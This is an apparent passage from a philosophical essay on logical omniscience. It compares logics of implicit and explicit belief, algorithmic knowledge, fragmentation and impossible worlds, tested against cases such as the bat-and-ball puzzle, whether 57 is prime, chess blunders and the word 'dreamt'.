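Hector Levesque, a computer scientist, proposed a logic with two kinds of belief. Lorini (2018), in *Rethinking Epistemic Logic with Belief Bases*, quotes his definitions: a person explicitly believes a sentence she actively holds to be true, and implicitly believes whatever follows from what she believes.

Levesque (1984), in *A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief*, replaced possible worlds with situations, in which a sentence can be true, false, both or neither. Someone explicitly believes what is true in every situation that fits her beliefs, and implicitly believes what is true in every ordinary possible world that fits them. This stops the derivation of closure at step 3. Logicians count "if φ, then ψ" as true whenever φ is false. So in a situation where φ is both true and false, φ and "if φ, then ψ" are both true, even if ψ is not.

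In this logic, someone can explicitly believe the two sentences of the puzzle and only implicitly believe that the ball costs 5 cents, which seems right. She can also explicitly believe that it costs 10 cents without explicitly believing everything else, because a situation can contain a contradiction. But no ordinary world fits her beliefs, so she implicitly believes every sentence, including that the ball costs a million dollars.

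The explanation also implies, oddly, that people miss the answer because they allow for a situation in which the bat both does and doesn't cost a dollar more than the ball. Most of them probably just haven't done the right sum. Besides, explicit belief in Levesque's logic still includes everything that follows by a weaker set of rules. For example, if someone believes a long combination of "ands" and "ors", she also believes every equivalent rearrangement of it, even though working one out might take her hours.

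Lorini's version is simpler. Each agent has a belief base, a list of sentences. An agent explicitly believes the sentences on her list and implicitly believes what follows from them and from the common ground, the background information that all agents share. Suppose arithmetic is common ground and her list contains the two sentences of the puzzle. Then she implicitly believes that the ball costs 5 cents, but she believes it explicitly only once she adds it to the list.

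This gets the distinction right, but it doesn't explain why one person adds 5 cents to her list and another adds 10. Adding 10 cents raises the same problem as before, because no world fits the resulting list. Lorini considers only agents whose lists are consistent, so the logic doesn't cover people who answer 10 cents, as most who have attempted the puzzle do.

### Aware of the answer and still rejecting it

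In *Belief, Awareness, and Limited Reasoning* (1985), Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern added an awareness condition. Each agent has a set of sentences she is aware of, and she explicitly knows φ if φ is in this set and holds in every world in W′.

This works well for people who lack a concept. In *Ignorance with(out) Grasping*, Kubyshkina and Petrolo (2026) adapt an example from the philosopher Robert Stalnaker about William III, king of England at the end of the 17th century. William may have known that England could avoid a war with France. It follows that England could avoid a nuclear war with France, but it would be strange to say William knew that, since he had no idea what a nuclear war was. Kubyshkina and Petrolo therefore make knowledge depend partly on whether the agent grasps what a sentence is about.

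However, everybody who reads about the bat and the ball knows what 5 cents is. If awareness means having a sentence in mind, a person might at first know the answer only implicitly because 5 cents hasn't occurred to her. Once someone asks her to consider whether the ball costs 5 cents, she is aware of that answer. Since it is true in the only world that fits the puzzle, Fagin and Halpern's definition predicts that she now knows it explicitly. Meyer and Frederick asked people almost exactly this question, and most still gave a wrong answer.

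One could rescue the definition by taking "aware of φ" to mean "able to work out whether φ is true", so that people who rejected 5 cents would count as unaware of it. But this only renames the ability they seem to lack, without explaining why they lack it.

Fagin and Halpern would not expect one condition to cover every case, since the journal version of their paper, *Belief, awareness, and limited reasoning* (1988), stresses that the problem of logical omniscience has several sources. Giordani's *A suitable semantics for implicit and explicit belief* goes further and rejects the idea that explicit belief is implicit belief plus awareness. The people who considered 5 cents and rejected it are a good reason to agree with Giordani.

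Awareness better describes the students who had memorised the fortress story. They could recall the story but weren't thinking about it while they worked on the tumour problem, and a reminder was enough for many of them to solve it. But the reminder made them aware only of the story, and they still had to think of the converging rays themselves.

### Knowledge as the output of a procedure

Halpern, Yoram Moses and Moshe Vardi suggested in 1994 that what an agent knows depends on how she computes it. She has an algorithm that takes a sentence and returns "Yes", "No" or "?", and she knows the sentence if the algorithm returns "Yes".

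The bat-and-ball puzzle shows the attraction of this idea. Write T for the total and D for the difference, and suppose the algorithm has to judge whether the ball costs n cents. Here are three ways it might work:

- **Subtraction.** Return "Yes" if n = T − D. With a total of 110 and a difference of 100, it accepts 10.
- **Exact check.** Return "Yes" if n + (n + D) = T. It accepts 5.
- **Rough check.** Take T − D as the price of the ball and D as the price of the bat. If these prices differ by D, give or take 20%, accept that price for the ball. Otherwise, use the exact check.

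The rough check accepts 10 when the difference is 100. When the difference is 60, it rejects 50 and leads to the right answer, 25. The 20% is only for illustration. People behave much like this, since far more solve the puzzle when the lure misses the required difference by a wide margin.

An algorithm that accepts 10 cents as the answer can't give the agent knowledge, because knowledge has to be true. Halpern and Pucella call an algorithm sound if it returns "Yes" only for sentences that the agent knows in the standard sense, so neither the subtraction nor the rough check is sound. In *Deductive Algorithmic Knowledge*, Pucella notes that an algorithm that may give wrong answers arguably produces belief instead of knowledge. This is an advantage when describing people who fall for a lure.

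But the definition doesn't predict that people will use the rough check. Psychologists had to discover this, and the logic gives a way to write it down. As Pucella points out, algorithmic knowledge has no interesting logical properties until someone specifies the kind of algorithm.

The definition also makes knowledge depend on the question. The woman who offers 57 as a prime might well use the digit rule if someone asked her directly whether 3 divides 57. Her algorithm would then return "Yes", so she would count as knowing that 3 divides 57 even while she was saying that 57 is prime. A fuller version of the theory lets the algorithm depend on the agent's state as well as on the sentence. This would allow for a difference between the two occasions, but again it would take experiments to find out what the difference is.

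Pucella proposes a more definite kind of algorithm, in which the agent applies a fixed set of deduction rules to what she has observed. In one example, an eavesdropper has an encrypted message, a second encrypted message that contains the key to the first, and the key to the second. Her rules let her decrypt the second message and then the first, so she explicitly knows the first message's contents. Without the key to the second message, her rules would not let her decrypt either one.

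For the bat-and-ball problem, one could give people all the rules of school algebra or leave some out, such as the rule for going from 2x = 10 to x = 5. A person without that rule might get stuck, but nearly everyone can halve 10. Someone with all the rules explicitly knows everything that follows from them, however many steps it takes, so she is still omniscient about the consequences of her own rules, though no longer about logic in general. The woman with the digit rule would explicitly know that 57 isn't prime.

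People who have just got the puzzle wrong pose a further problem for Pucella's systems, in which additional information never removes a conclusion. Anyone who can conclude that $100 and $10 differ by $90 should still conclude this after reading the puzzle. She would also have the puzzle's statement that the difference is $100, so she would hold two incompatible beliefs. But in the experiment, most people who had worked out these prices themselves asserted only that the difference was $100. Reading the puzzle seems to have stopped them from drawing a conclusion that is obvious to people who haven't read it.

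It is fairly easy to make a logic fit someone who answers 10 cents to the bat-and-ball puzzle. Halpern and Pucella review a proof that awareness, algorithms, impossible worlds and plain lists of sentences can each represent an agent who knows any finite set of sentences. The proof uses agents who consider no ordinary world possible. If an agent has to consider at least one world possible, awareness can no longer represent someone who believes both sentences of the puzzle and also that the ball costs 10 cents, because her beliefs must all be true together in some world. Algorithms and lists can still represent her. So people who hold such beliefs are evidence against the stricter version of awareness, but we can't choose among the other approaches from their answers alone.

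### Limits on how far an agent can reason

Another repair lets agents draw some conclusions but limits how far they can go. Chen, Saffidine and Schwering (2018), in *The Complexity of Limited Belief Reasoning*, study a logic that divides beliefs into levels. Level 0 contains the agent's explicit beliefs and anything she can derive from them by simple elimination, such as B from "A or B" and "not A". Each further level allows one more case split, in which the agent picks a quantity, tries each possible value, and keeps whatever is true in every case.

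In one example, Sally's father is either Frank or Fred. If Frank is her father, Frank is rich, and if Fred is her father, Fred is rich. At level 1, the agent can consider the two possible fathers separately. One of the men is rich in each case, so the agent believes that Frank or Fred is rich.

The bat-and-ball puzzle also takes one split, on the price of the ball. If the ball costs 10 cents, the bat must cost $1.00 to give the right total but $1.10 to give the right difference, which is a contradiction. Every other price except 5 cents also leads to a contradiction. So an agent at level 1 believes that the ball costs 5 cents, while an agent at level 0 doesn't.

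Level 0 doesn't describe people who fail the puzzle, because a person at level 0 would have no answer, whereas most people give one confidently. A higher level wouldn't lead them to 10 cents either, because everything at every level follows from the agent's explicit beliefs. The versions with differences of $60 and $100 each take exactly one split, yet far more people solve the $60 version.

The levels fit the case of 57 even less well. If the woman explicitly believes the digit rule as it applies to 57, that 5 + 7 = 12, and that 3 divides 12, then simple elimination shows that 3 divides 57. This requires no split, so the logic puts the conclusion at level 0, among her explicit beliefs. The conclusion of a chain of a thousand such steps would also be at level 0.

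The levels make more sense for computers, which Chen and colleagues had in mind. They report that low levels have been enough for Sudoku and Minesweeper. At any fixed level, the time a computer needs grows at a manageable rate as the problem gets bigger. But if the level can grow with the problem, limited reasoning seems to become harder than unlimited reasoning. An agent who can make only a few splits has to choose them well, and she may reach a conclusion only if she starts with the right quantity. Mathematical solutions can likewise be short but hard to find.

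*Depth-bounded Epistemic Logic* (Arthaud and Rinard, 2023) limits a different kind of depth: how deeply "knows that" is nested in a statement. For example, "Ann knows that Bob knows that it is raining" has depth 2. This limit is useful for the muddy children puzzle, because a child needs a depth of at least k − 1 to solve it when there are k muddy children. But statements about the prices of a bat and a ball have depth 0, and the logic keeps the usual closure principle for everything within an agent's depth. Even the shallowest agent who knows the premises of the bat-and-ball puzzle therefore knows that the ball costs 5 cents.

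### A number that is hard to factor until one sees how

The repairs that limit computation work best when the computation is long. In the possible-worlds model, anyone who knows a number also knows its factors, since they are the same in every possible world. But factoring a 30-digit product of two primes of similar size by trying one possible factor after another could take about a million billion steps. Codes that rely on large numbers being hard to factor would be useless if people knew the factors automatically. Halpern and Pucella give this as one reason that message security needs a logic of agents who aren't omniscient.

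Smaller numbers can also be hard to factor in limited time. Futility Closet's *The Clever Way* (2020) reprints the mathematician Carl Pomerance's recollection of a school contest in which he had five minutes to factor 8051. He thought that nobody would set a problem that required dividing by one prime after another, so he spent a couple of minutes looking for a clever way. He then got worried and started dividing, but too late to solve the problem.

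Dividing by the primes in order, he would have had to get to 83, the 23rd prime, before finding a factor. The clever way takes one line:

8051 = 8100 − 49 = 90² − 7² = (90 − 7)(90 + 7) = 83 × 97.

Pomerance very probably knew the rule that a² − b² = (a − b)(a + b), which is ordinary school algebra. If so, it was another piece of inert knowledge. A bare hint might not have helped him much, because he had already told himself there must be a trick. He needed to notice that 8051 is just below 90², which is easy to check but doesn't occur to everyone.

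How hard a number is to factor therefore depends on the method one tries. For 8049, which is only 2 smaller, checking for small divisors works better. Its digits add up to 21, so it is divisible by 3, and 8049 = 3 × 2683. Looking for a difference of squares, starting from 90² and going up one number at a time, would succeed only at the 1,254th attempt, with 1343² − 1340². Since neither method is best for both numbers, a student who knows both still has to guess which to try first.

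A logic can represent Pomerance's failure quite well with an algorithm that divides by primes and runs out of time. It can't explain the answer of 10 cents to the bat-and-ball puzzle in the same way. The puzzle takes one subtraction and one halving, and people who answer 10 cents have already done the subtraction. So the amount of computation can't be what stops them from solving it, although it may explain why they prefer a rough check to an exact one.

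### Probabilities for things not yet proved

One can also ask how confident someone should be in an answer before she has worked it out. Ordinary probability theory does not help, because it also assumes omniscience by requiring B to be at least as probable as A whenever A implies B. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with the claim that the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7. If the claim is true, then 1 + 1 = 2 implies it, since every statement implies a mathematical truth. A perfectly coherent reasoner would then have to be as sure of the digit as she is that 1 + 1 = 2.

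The philosopher Ian Hacking proposed in 1967 that people need to obey such rules only for implications they have established. This makes it reasonable to be unsure about the price of the ball until one has done the algebra. But as Garrabrant and colleagues point out, the proposal leaves open what probability one should give a claim before working it out.

Garrabrant and colleagues treat probabilities as prices in a market. A share in a mathematical claim pays a dollar if the claim is true, and the reasoner's probability for the claim is the price at which the reasoner will buy or sell a share. A trader beats the market if its possible profits grow without limit while its possible losses stay limited. A reasoner meets the standard if no trader whose strategy can be computed reasonably quickly can beat the market. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer program can meet this standard.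 For example, such a reasoner eventually learns to assign a probability of about 10% to the claim that some distant digit of π is a 7, provided there is no quick way to predict the digits.

This standard is demanding in the long run but implies very little about any particular problem. A reasoner who meets it could be wrong about the ball for a long time, because a trader can make only a limited profit from one mistake. Garrabrant and colleagues also say that the way their program changes its probabilities isn't very transparent, and they leave a better understanding of the individual steps, which matter most for the puzzle, to future work. Most people who answer 10 cents also seem completely sure of it, so a rule for handling doubt would help them less than a reason to doubt their answer.

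### Why another premise is not enough

All these logics treat knowledge as a matter of having sentences or ruling out worlds. Lewis Carroll, who taught mathematics at Oxford and wrote *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, gave a reason to think this leaves something out. In his short dialogue *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles* (1895), they discuss a triangle and two premises:

- (A) Things that are equal to the same are equal to each other.
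- (B) Two sides of this triangle are equal to the same.

Achilles expects the Tortoise to conclude (Z), that the two sides are equal to each other. The Tortoise accepts A and B but doesn't yet accept Z, and asks Achilles to make him. Achilles gets him to accept a further premise, (C), that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise still doesn't accept Z. He argues that he has no reason to unless it is also true that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true. Achilles adds this as premise D, but the same objection applies again, so the list of premises keeps growing and they never reach Z.

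The usual moral is that a rule of inference isn't another premise. The Tortoise has to draw the conclusion at some point, and writing another sentence in the notebook is no substitute. Pucella's logic reflects this difference by keeping deduction rules separate from the facts they apply to, whereas Lorini's belief base contains only sentences. Adding φ and "if φ, then ψ" to the base doesn't add ψ, and neither does adding the further premise that the two together imply ψ.

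Extra premises can still help ordinary people. If someone tells the woman that 57 is divisible by 3 because its digits add up to 12, she will see at once that it isn't prime. She still has to make an inference, but it is an easy one. A teacher who only repeats the digit rule is more like Achilles, and the language model that could recite its codebook but not use it from memory is much like the Tortoise.

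### Crediting other people with conclusions

Closure is plainly false of people, but it may seem natural partly because we tend to attribute our own deductions to others. In *Omniscience errors in mental state reasoning*, Bio and Khemlani (2023) gave 59 people problems such as this one: Ash knows that if it's 1:30 pm, then it is a dove. It's 1:30 pm. What follows?

It follows that it is a dove, but not that Ash knows this, because Ash may not know what time it is. Participants answered by clicking on words and phrases to build a sentence, or they could choose "nothing follows". They credited Ash with the conclusion 81% of the time, and 92% of the time when Ash only believed the "if" sentence.

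They may reasonably have assumed that Ash had a watch. A second experiment, with 54 people, therefore sometimes put the missing fact out of the character's reach. For example, Taylor is in the study and knows that if there is a map in the office, the password is "cherry". There is a map in the office, but the office is locked. People still credited characters like Taylor with the conclusion 33% of the time, compared with 54% when the character could get into the room. Some may have done so because the buttons included phrases like "Taylor knows that".

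These people attributed more knowledge than follows from the closure principle. Even in Hintikka's logic, it doesn't follow that Taylor knows the password, because we aren't told that Taylor knows about the map. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether people believe in closure. But if they attribute conclusions to someone who lacks one of the premises, they will probably do so even more readily when the person knows all of them. Anyone who has just seen that the ball costs 5 cents may think that a person who read the same two sentences must really have known it. It would be useful to repeat the experiment with characters who know every premise of a longer deduction, such as the one about 57, and to ask what the characters know before they have thought about it.

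### Which closure principles fail

Jago lists seven principles that logicians have discussed under the name of logical omniscience. Two are equivalent, which leaves six, and the cases bear on these in different ways. The table also includes the principle about competent deduction, which isn't on Jago's list.

| Principle | Do the cases refute it? | Why |
|---|---|---|
| She knows every logical truth | Yes | It is such a truth that the puzzle's two sentences imply a price of 5 cents |
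| If she knows φ, and φ entails ψ, she knows ψ | Yes | 57, the bat and the ball, Erdős problem 281 |
| If she knows φ, and φ and ψ are equivalent, she knows ψ | Yes | The puzzle's two sentences are equivalent to a statement of the two prices |
| If she knows φ and knows "if φ, then ψ", she knows ψ | Not quite | See below |
| If she knows "φ and ψ", she knows φ and knows ψ | No | No case is of this kind |
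| If she knows φ, she knows "φ or ψ" | No | It fails only for someone who, like William III, lacks a concept that ψ requires |
| If she knows φ and competently deduces ψ from it, she knows ψ | No | The people who failed had not made the deduction |

Deriving the price of the ball takes arithmetic as well as logic. But the principles still fail, because nearly everybody knows the few sums involved, and we can add those sums to the premises.

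The principle about known implications is harder to judge, because in most of the cases, as with 57, one can reply that people never knew the conditional. The codebook model comes closer to a counterexample, because its training texts stated the replacement outright and the symbol was in its input. But a defender of the principle can deny that a model knows a rule just because it can recite it.

The defender could say the same about people, and about the Tortoise. Perhaps nobody really knows that if φ, then ψ unless she is ready to conclude ψ once she has φ in mind. This protects the principle but makes it much less interesting, because it now applies only to people who are already prepared to draw the conclusion.

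None of these cases is a counterexample to the principle about competent deduction. Bassok and Holyoak's algebra student who got 60 metres per second for a train travelling at 65 had miscounted, so the deduction wasn't competent. The people who considered $5 and rejected it made either no deduction or a careless one. After a short explanation, many people could work out such prices, and there is no reason to deny that they then knew the answers. People's mistakes about bats and balls won't settle whether the principle has other exceptions, which is a question for philosophers who think that knowledge must track the truth.

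## Chess blunders and words ending in "mt": information stored but not reached

Refuting a closure principle doesn't explain the state of someone who has every fact they need and still can't give the answer. Two examples show how hard that state is to describe.

In *Logical omniscience*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz (2026) uses his own poor chess as an example. He makes a move that lets his opponent checkmate him in two. Someone then explains the mistake: the opponent can move a bishop, leaving him only two possible replies, each of which allows a checkmate. He already knew how all the pieces move and could see the whole board, so the explanation gives him no new information.

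The other example is a question from the philosophers Adam Elga and Agustín Rayo: is there an English word that ends in "mt"? A person can get stuck on this although she has known how to spell "dreamt" since childhood. Elga and Rayo (2019) point out in *Fragmentation and information access* that if somebody told her "dreamt" ends in "mt", she might well think she knew that already.

In both cases it seems wrong to say the person lacked information. But the speaker only has to recall one fact, whereas the chess player can see all the facts and has to combine them.

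### A proof without any news

Schwarz also describes how he explained the digit rule for divisibility by 3 to his ten-year-old daughter. For a two-digit number with digits a and b, the explanation has three steps:

1. The number is 10a + b.
2. Since 10a = 9a + a, the number is also 9a + (a + b).
3. 3 always divides 9a, so dividing the number by 3 leaves the same remainder as dividing a + b by 3.

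For 57, this gives 45 + 12. Longer numbers work the same way, because 100 is 99 + 1, 1,000 is 999 + 1, and so on.

According to Schwarz, his daughter could not have said "oh, I didn't know that" at any point. He concludes that he only helped her make explicit what she knew all along.

This is right about the steps but slightly overstates how easy the proof is to find. Few ten-year-olds would find it if told only to think again about why the rule works. Splitting 10a into 9a + a doesn't occur to everyone, even though nobody would dispute it. The girl was much like the boy in the *Meno*, who could follow an argument about the diagonal but had not thought of the diagonal himself. Still, Schwarz is right that she was not missing any particular fact, and a theory of implicit knowledge should be able to describe her case.

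### Ignorance about sentences

Robert Stalnaker's *Inquiry* (1984) is the best-known attempt to do this without giving up possible worlds. Stalnaker treated a belief as a state that normally carries information about the surroundings and guides action, and whose content is a set of possible worlds. But mathematical truths hold in every possible world, so on this view anyone who believes one believes them all. *Fragmentation, metalinguistic ignorance, and logical omniscience* (Bjerring and Tang 2023) sets out Stalnaker's two-part answer and then argues against it.

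In the first part, Stalnaker treats ignorance of mathematics as ignorance of what sentences express. Some cases clearly fit this description. Schwarz gives the example of a man in a T-shirt who says he doesn't know if it's warmer than 50 degrees Fahrenheit. The man knows it's warmer than 10 degrees Celsius, which is the same temperature, but he doesn't know what "50 degrees Fahrenheit" means.

We can treat the number 57 similarly. If people counted in base eight, "57" would stand for 5 × 8 + 7 = 47, and the sentence "57 is prime" would be true. So the sentence is true in some possible worlds, although the number we call 57 is not prime in any possible world. On Stalnaker's account, the woman who takes 57 for a prime has failed to rule out worlds in which the sentence is true.

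But she knows that people count in base ten. Once she has ruled out the worlds in which the numerals and the word "prime" mean something else, "57 is prime" is false in all the worlds that remain, so she should know that it is false. Stalnaker saw this difficulty and put it in terms of logic. Someone who knows that the axioms of a system are true, and that its rules lead only from truths to truths, would know that every theorem is true.

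### A mind in fragments

The second part of Stalnaker's answer is fragmentation. A person can have several belief states at once, each guiding her in some situations and not others. Each state is consistent and contains everything that follows from it, but if she believes one premise in one state and a second premise in another, she may not believe a conclusion that requires both. In his view, deduction consists in combining these states.

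David Lewis had described a mind like this in *Logic for Equivocators* (1982). He used to think that Nassau Street in Princeton ran roughly east to west, that the railroad nearby ran roughly north to south, and that the two were roughly parallel, which can't all be true. Lewis said that different fragments of his beliefs came into action in different situations, and that no fragment contained all three. When he noticed the conflict, he concluded that the street and the railroad both ran roughly northeast to southwest.

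Many people who fail the bat-and-ball puzzle have beliefs of the same form. They believe that the bat and ball cost $110 together, that the bat costs $100, and that the bat costs $100 more than the ball. Any two of these could be true together (the last two would make the ball free), but not all three. No possible world fits all of such a person's beliefs, which caused trouble for the logics of belief, but each fragment fits some possible world.

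In the case of 57, one fragment would contain the digit rule and guide the woman when someone asks her about divisibility. Another would guide her when she looks for a prime between 50 and 60. This fits her behavior, but it does not yet explain why her knowledge should be divided at just that point.

### Information for a purpose

Elga and Rayo develop the idea by asking what information is available for a given purpose. They compare an ordinary phone book with a reverse phone book, which contains the same information but is sorted by number. Hackers in the early 1980s prized reverse phone books because they could look up the name for a number in seconds. With an ordinary phone book, they would have had to read hundreds of pages.

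Human memory can be just as one-sided. In another of their examples, Jack can say at once that his neighbour Beatrice Ogden lives in apartment 23-H, but when someone asks who lives in 23-H, he can't think of her name. If we say simply that he believes Beatrice Ogden lives there, we should expect him to answer both questions, and if we say he doesn't, we should expect him to answer neither. Elga and Rayo therefore describe him with what they call an access table, which lists the information he can use on each kind of occasion. The person who is stuck on words ending in "mt" has a table like this:

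| Occasion | Information she can use |
|---|---|
| Writing about a dream | How to spell "dreamt" |
| Answering "Is 'dreamt' a word that ends in 'mt'?" | How to spell "dreamt" |
| Filling in four blanks followed by "mt" | Nothing relevant |

Meyer and Frederick's results suggest the following table for an imaginary person who corrects her answer about the price of the ball after a hint. The table combines findings from different groups of participants. Some entries can be false, because Elga and Rayo count false information too.

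| Occasion | Information she uses |
|---|---|
| Comparing a $100 bat with a $10 ball, without the puzzle | The prices differ by $90 |
| Solving the puzzle | The ball costs $10 |
| Comparing her own two prices after solving it | The prices differ by $100 |
| Trying again after hearing that $10 is wrong | The ball costs $5 |

The tables can also describe skills. Elga and Rayo mention that cyclists usually begin a right turn by steering left, though most would say they steer right. The information is available to them when they ride but not when they explain how. The coconut seller who used the distributive law at the stall and broke it on paper would have a similar table.

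The entry about her own prices is awkward if every entry has to be a set of possible worlds, because $100 and $10 don't differ by $100 in any world. Perhaps on that occasion she uses only the puzzle's statement about the difference and ignores the prices she has just worked out, but the question was about those prices. Elga and Rayo could instead follow Stalnaker and say that she is mistaken about the sentence "$100 and $10 differ by $100", though that would be a strange way to explain a mistake about money.

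### How thinking fits in

*Fragmentation and logical omniscience* (Elga and Rayo, 2021) uses the tables to explain how somebody can be good at logic without knowing all its results. A reasonable person should be at least as confident that it is sunny as that it is sunny and windy, since the second obviously implies the first. A natural rule would require this only for obvious steps, but it would also make her confident of the conclusions of long proofs, which often consist of such steps. If A leads to B, B to C and C to D, each by an obvious step, and her confidence never falls from one sentence to the next, it can't be lower for D than for A.

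Elga and Rayo's way out is to spread the steps over the table. A step has to be available to her only on occasions when she is attending to the sentences involved. They illustrate this with Dr Watson, to whom an associate of Moriarty offers a bet. For £5, Watson can win £100 if a certain complicated sentence about the weather is true. The sentence joins two parts with "and":

- Either it is sunny and not windy, or it is sunny.
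- It is not both windy and sunny, and either it is sunny and windy or it is windy.

Watson can work out the sentence one piece at a time. The first part is true exactly when it is sunny. In the second, "either it is sunny and windy or it is windy" is equivalent to "it is windy", so the second part means that it is windy and not sunny. The sentence therefore contradicts itself, and he declines the bet. In Elga and Rayo's model, each piece he attends to makes a little more information available on every later occasion. They treat thinking as an action he can choose, like taking the bet, and should choose when it is worth the effort.

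This improves on the models in which knowledge is closed from the start, because Watson reaches the conclusion only after doing some work. Elga and Rayo describe the logician Gottlob Frege in the same terms. He understood the system he had invented, and every obvious consequence of its axioms was available to him on some occasion. But he had not combined the ones that led to a contradiction until Bertrand Russell pointed it out in a 1902 letter.

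### Too much in each fragment

Each fragment still contains everything that follows from it, which Bjerring and Tang argue is far too much. Suppose one fragment of the woman's mind contains the simple facts that 3 divides 3 and that whenever 3 divides a number, it also divides that number plus 3. Starting from 3 and adding 3 eighteen times gives 57, so the fragment also contains the information that 3 divides 57, and likewise for 3,000,003 and every other multiple of 3. The same is true if we treat this as information about sentences, provided that she knows what the sentences mean. Bjerring and Tang show that, in general, a fragment containing some premises and the rules for reasoning from them also contains everything the rules produce.

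One could divide her mind further and put the two facts in separate fragments. But if people can't hold even two such facts together, it's hard to explain the simple inferences they make all the time. Bjerring and Tang also know of no cognitive science findings that suggest minds are so finely divided.

Another reply is that she may know the general rule without knowing what it implies for 54. Bjerring and Tang ask what could stop her from seeing this if she understands the rule and already knows that 3 divides 54. Elga and Rayo could answer that she hasn't thought of 54, which seems right. This answer works less well for Bjerring and Tang's own example, in which each new sentence only repeats and joins sentences she is already thinking about. Even for 54, Elga and Rayo would have to say that no fragment contains the rule in its general form, because if the rule is true in all the worlds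 of a fragment, it holds there for 54 whether she thinks of 54 or not. That is hard to accept about someone who can state the rule.

In *A Metalinguistic and Computational Approach to the Problem of Mathematical Omniscience*, Zeynep Soysal defends the first part of Stalnaker's account but thinks fragmentation can't rescue it. She imagines a woman called Ola who writes down all the axioms and rules and sets out to prove a theorem. Ola has one task, and everything she needs for it is on the page. It seems ad hoc to insist that her knowledge must be divided because she hasn't yet found the proof.

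On Soysal's own account, a person knows that a mathematical sentence is true only if she has that information and a procedure that reliably lets her act on it within some limit of time and effort. Ola's procedures let her list the axioms but don't yet lead her to the theorem, so she has the information that it is true without knowing it. This account resembles the logic in which an agent knows whatever her algorithm accepts, but Soysal keeps possible worlds as the content of knowledge and ties the procedures to a wider range of actions than answering "yes".

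This view has the advantage of allowing people to know the same thing in better and worse ways. Soysal compares someone who can work out that 197 × 49 = 9,653 in her head with someone who has memorised it. Both know the product, but only the first is likely to know 198 × 49 as well. A new instance of a problem is meant to test for this difference. But Soysal leaves open how much time and effort a person may use, and suggests that it depends on the situation. If the limit is generous, her view has the same odd result for the woman and 57 as the logic of algorithms.

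### Two facts or eight

Schwarz (2004), in *Reasoning III (Fragmentation)*, had already objected that fragmentation misdescribes bad chess. When he chose a poor move, he was thinking about both the rules and the position of the pieces, so missing a consequence doesn't always mean that the premises are in different fragments.

A reader commented that a strong player who looks thirty moves ahead and a weak one who looks only three might both know the rules and the position, yet choose the wrong move because they hadn't looked far enough. This is surely the right account of bad chess, but, as Schwarz replied, it isn't fragmentation. The rules and the position together determine which move is best, so a fragment that contained both would also contain the best move.

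In 2026 he argued that people can often combine two or three relevant facts and act on the result, but not seven or eight. The mate in two requires about six facts: the bishop can move there, only two replies are then possible, each reply allows a certain move, and each of those moves is checkmate. A player who sees at once that one of the final moves is checkmate may still miss the mate in two.

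One could represent this by giving her a separate fragment for every pair and every group of three that she can combine. For eight facts, that would take 28 + 56 = 84 fragments, and they would only list what she can do. Elga and Rayo's account of attention does better because it lets a person attend to only a few sentences at once. But in their simple model she remembers everything she has worked out, so a proof with a hundred steps takes longer than one with three but is otherwise no harder. They say they left out forgetting for simplicity. In chess, forgetting may matter most, because a player has often lost track of the reply to one move by the time she has worked out the reply to the next.

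Schwarz concludes that the general problem is storage and retrieval. A person has to get information in the form she needs from a memory that holds much of it in other forms. This can fail because the conversion is too hard or the memory is badly indexed, among other reasons. The speaker who can't think of "dreamt" seems to have a bad index, since people find words more easily by their meaning or first letters than by their last two letters. The chess player, by contrast, has nothing to look up. Schwarz doesn't offer a model of his own and isn't sure a simple one exists.

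The article *Fragmentation and Representation Processing* starts from an imaginary machine that Stalnaker used to illustrate information that is present but not accessible. The machine receives two whole numbers. One component registers whether the first number is odd or even, and another does the same for the second. Together, their results determine whether the sum is odd or even, but the machine can't act on this information until someone adds a third component that compares the other two.

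The article also describes a machine that tests whether one formula follows from another by transforming the first, step by step, within a time limit. It may get from A to B in time, and from B to C, but not from A to C. It fails because it runs out of time, much as Pomerance did with 8051, and no part of it has to be in a separate belief state. The machine therefore accepts each step but misses the conclusion, which Bjerring and Tang say fragmentation can't account for. Stalnaker himself accepted that fragmentation is only one reason people can't use information they have. The article proposes to explain all such cases by how a mind processes its information, but says that nobody can do this for human beings without experiments on how hard each kind of inference is for them.

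### Impossible worlds

Other philosophers keep the idea that knowledge rules out worlds, but add impossible worlds. If the woman thinks that 57 might be prime, they include a world in which it is. Her knowledge is then no longer closed, because the digit rule and all the relevant sums can be true in such a world even though 57 is prime there.

Schwarz doubts that this helps with chess. On this account, when he missed the checkmate, he was allowing for an impossible situation in which his move was safe. Perhaps the bishop couldn't move there in that situation, or could but wasn't a threat. Neither fits what he was thinking, since he would have denied both if asked. He also objects that the account represents him as unsure how things are, when his trouble was that he couldn't use what he knew.

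A defender could reply that the impossible situation doesn't need an explanation of why the move is safe. All the facts about the pieces hold in it, and so does the false conclusion that there is no checkmate. This reply would describe what Schwarz failed to rule out, but it would not explain why he failed or why a few words of explanation were enough to change that.

Elga and Rayo's argument about chains also raises a problem about which impossible worlds to allow. If we exclude every world that breaks an obvious rule of reasoning, each remaining world contains whatever can be reached by obvious steps, including the results of long proofs. If we allow worlds that break these rules, we can't explain why nobody seriously considers that it might be sunny and windy but not sunny. Bjerring and Tang still think impossible worlds deserve further work, given the difficulties with fragmentation.

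The speaker who can't think of "dreamt" when asked for a word ending in "mt" is better evidence for Schwarz's complaint than the chess player, because her case involves nothing impossible. English could have spelled the word differently, so there are ordinary possible worlds in which it doesn't end in "mt". But nobody stuck on the question thinks she might be in one of them. Adding impossible worlds to the model can't improve its description of her.

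Access tables also have some trouble with her. In Elga and Rayo's full version, the entry for each occasion gives a probability for everything, and the entry for the occasion when she is stuck gives a low probability that "dreamt" has its usual spelling. Bjerring and Tang observe that the probability that it is spelled some other way must then be high, although she has no tendency to think so. Elga and Rayo reply that what she believes depends on the whole table and not on one entry, which avoids giving her a false belief about spelling. But the entry still represents her failure to find the word as a mistake about the word, which is close to what Schwarz objects to in impossible worlds.

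### Prediction or description

Access tables can easily describe the effects of hints. The students who had memorised the fortress story would have one entry for solving the tumour problem without a hint and another for solving it after hearing that a story might help. If the hint had made no difference, the two entries would have been the same, as they would be for the market sellers, whom hints did not help. Since the tables can describe either result, neither result is evidence for them.

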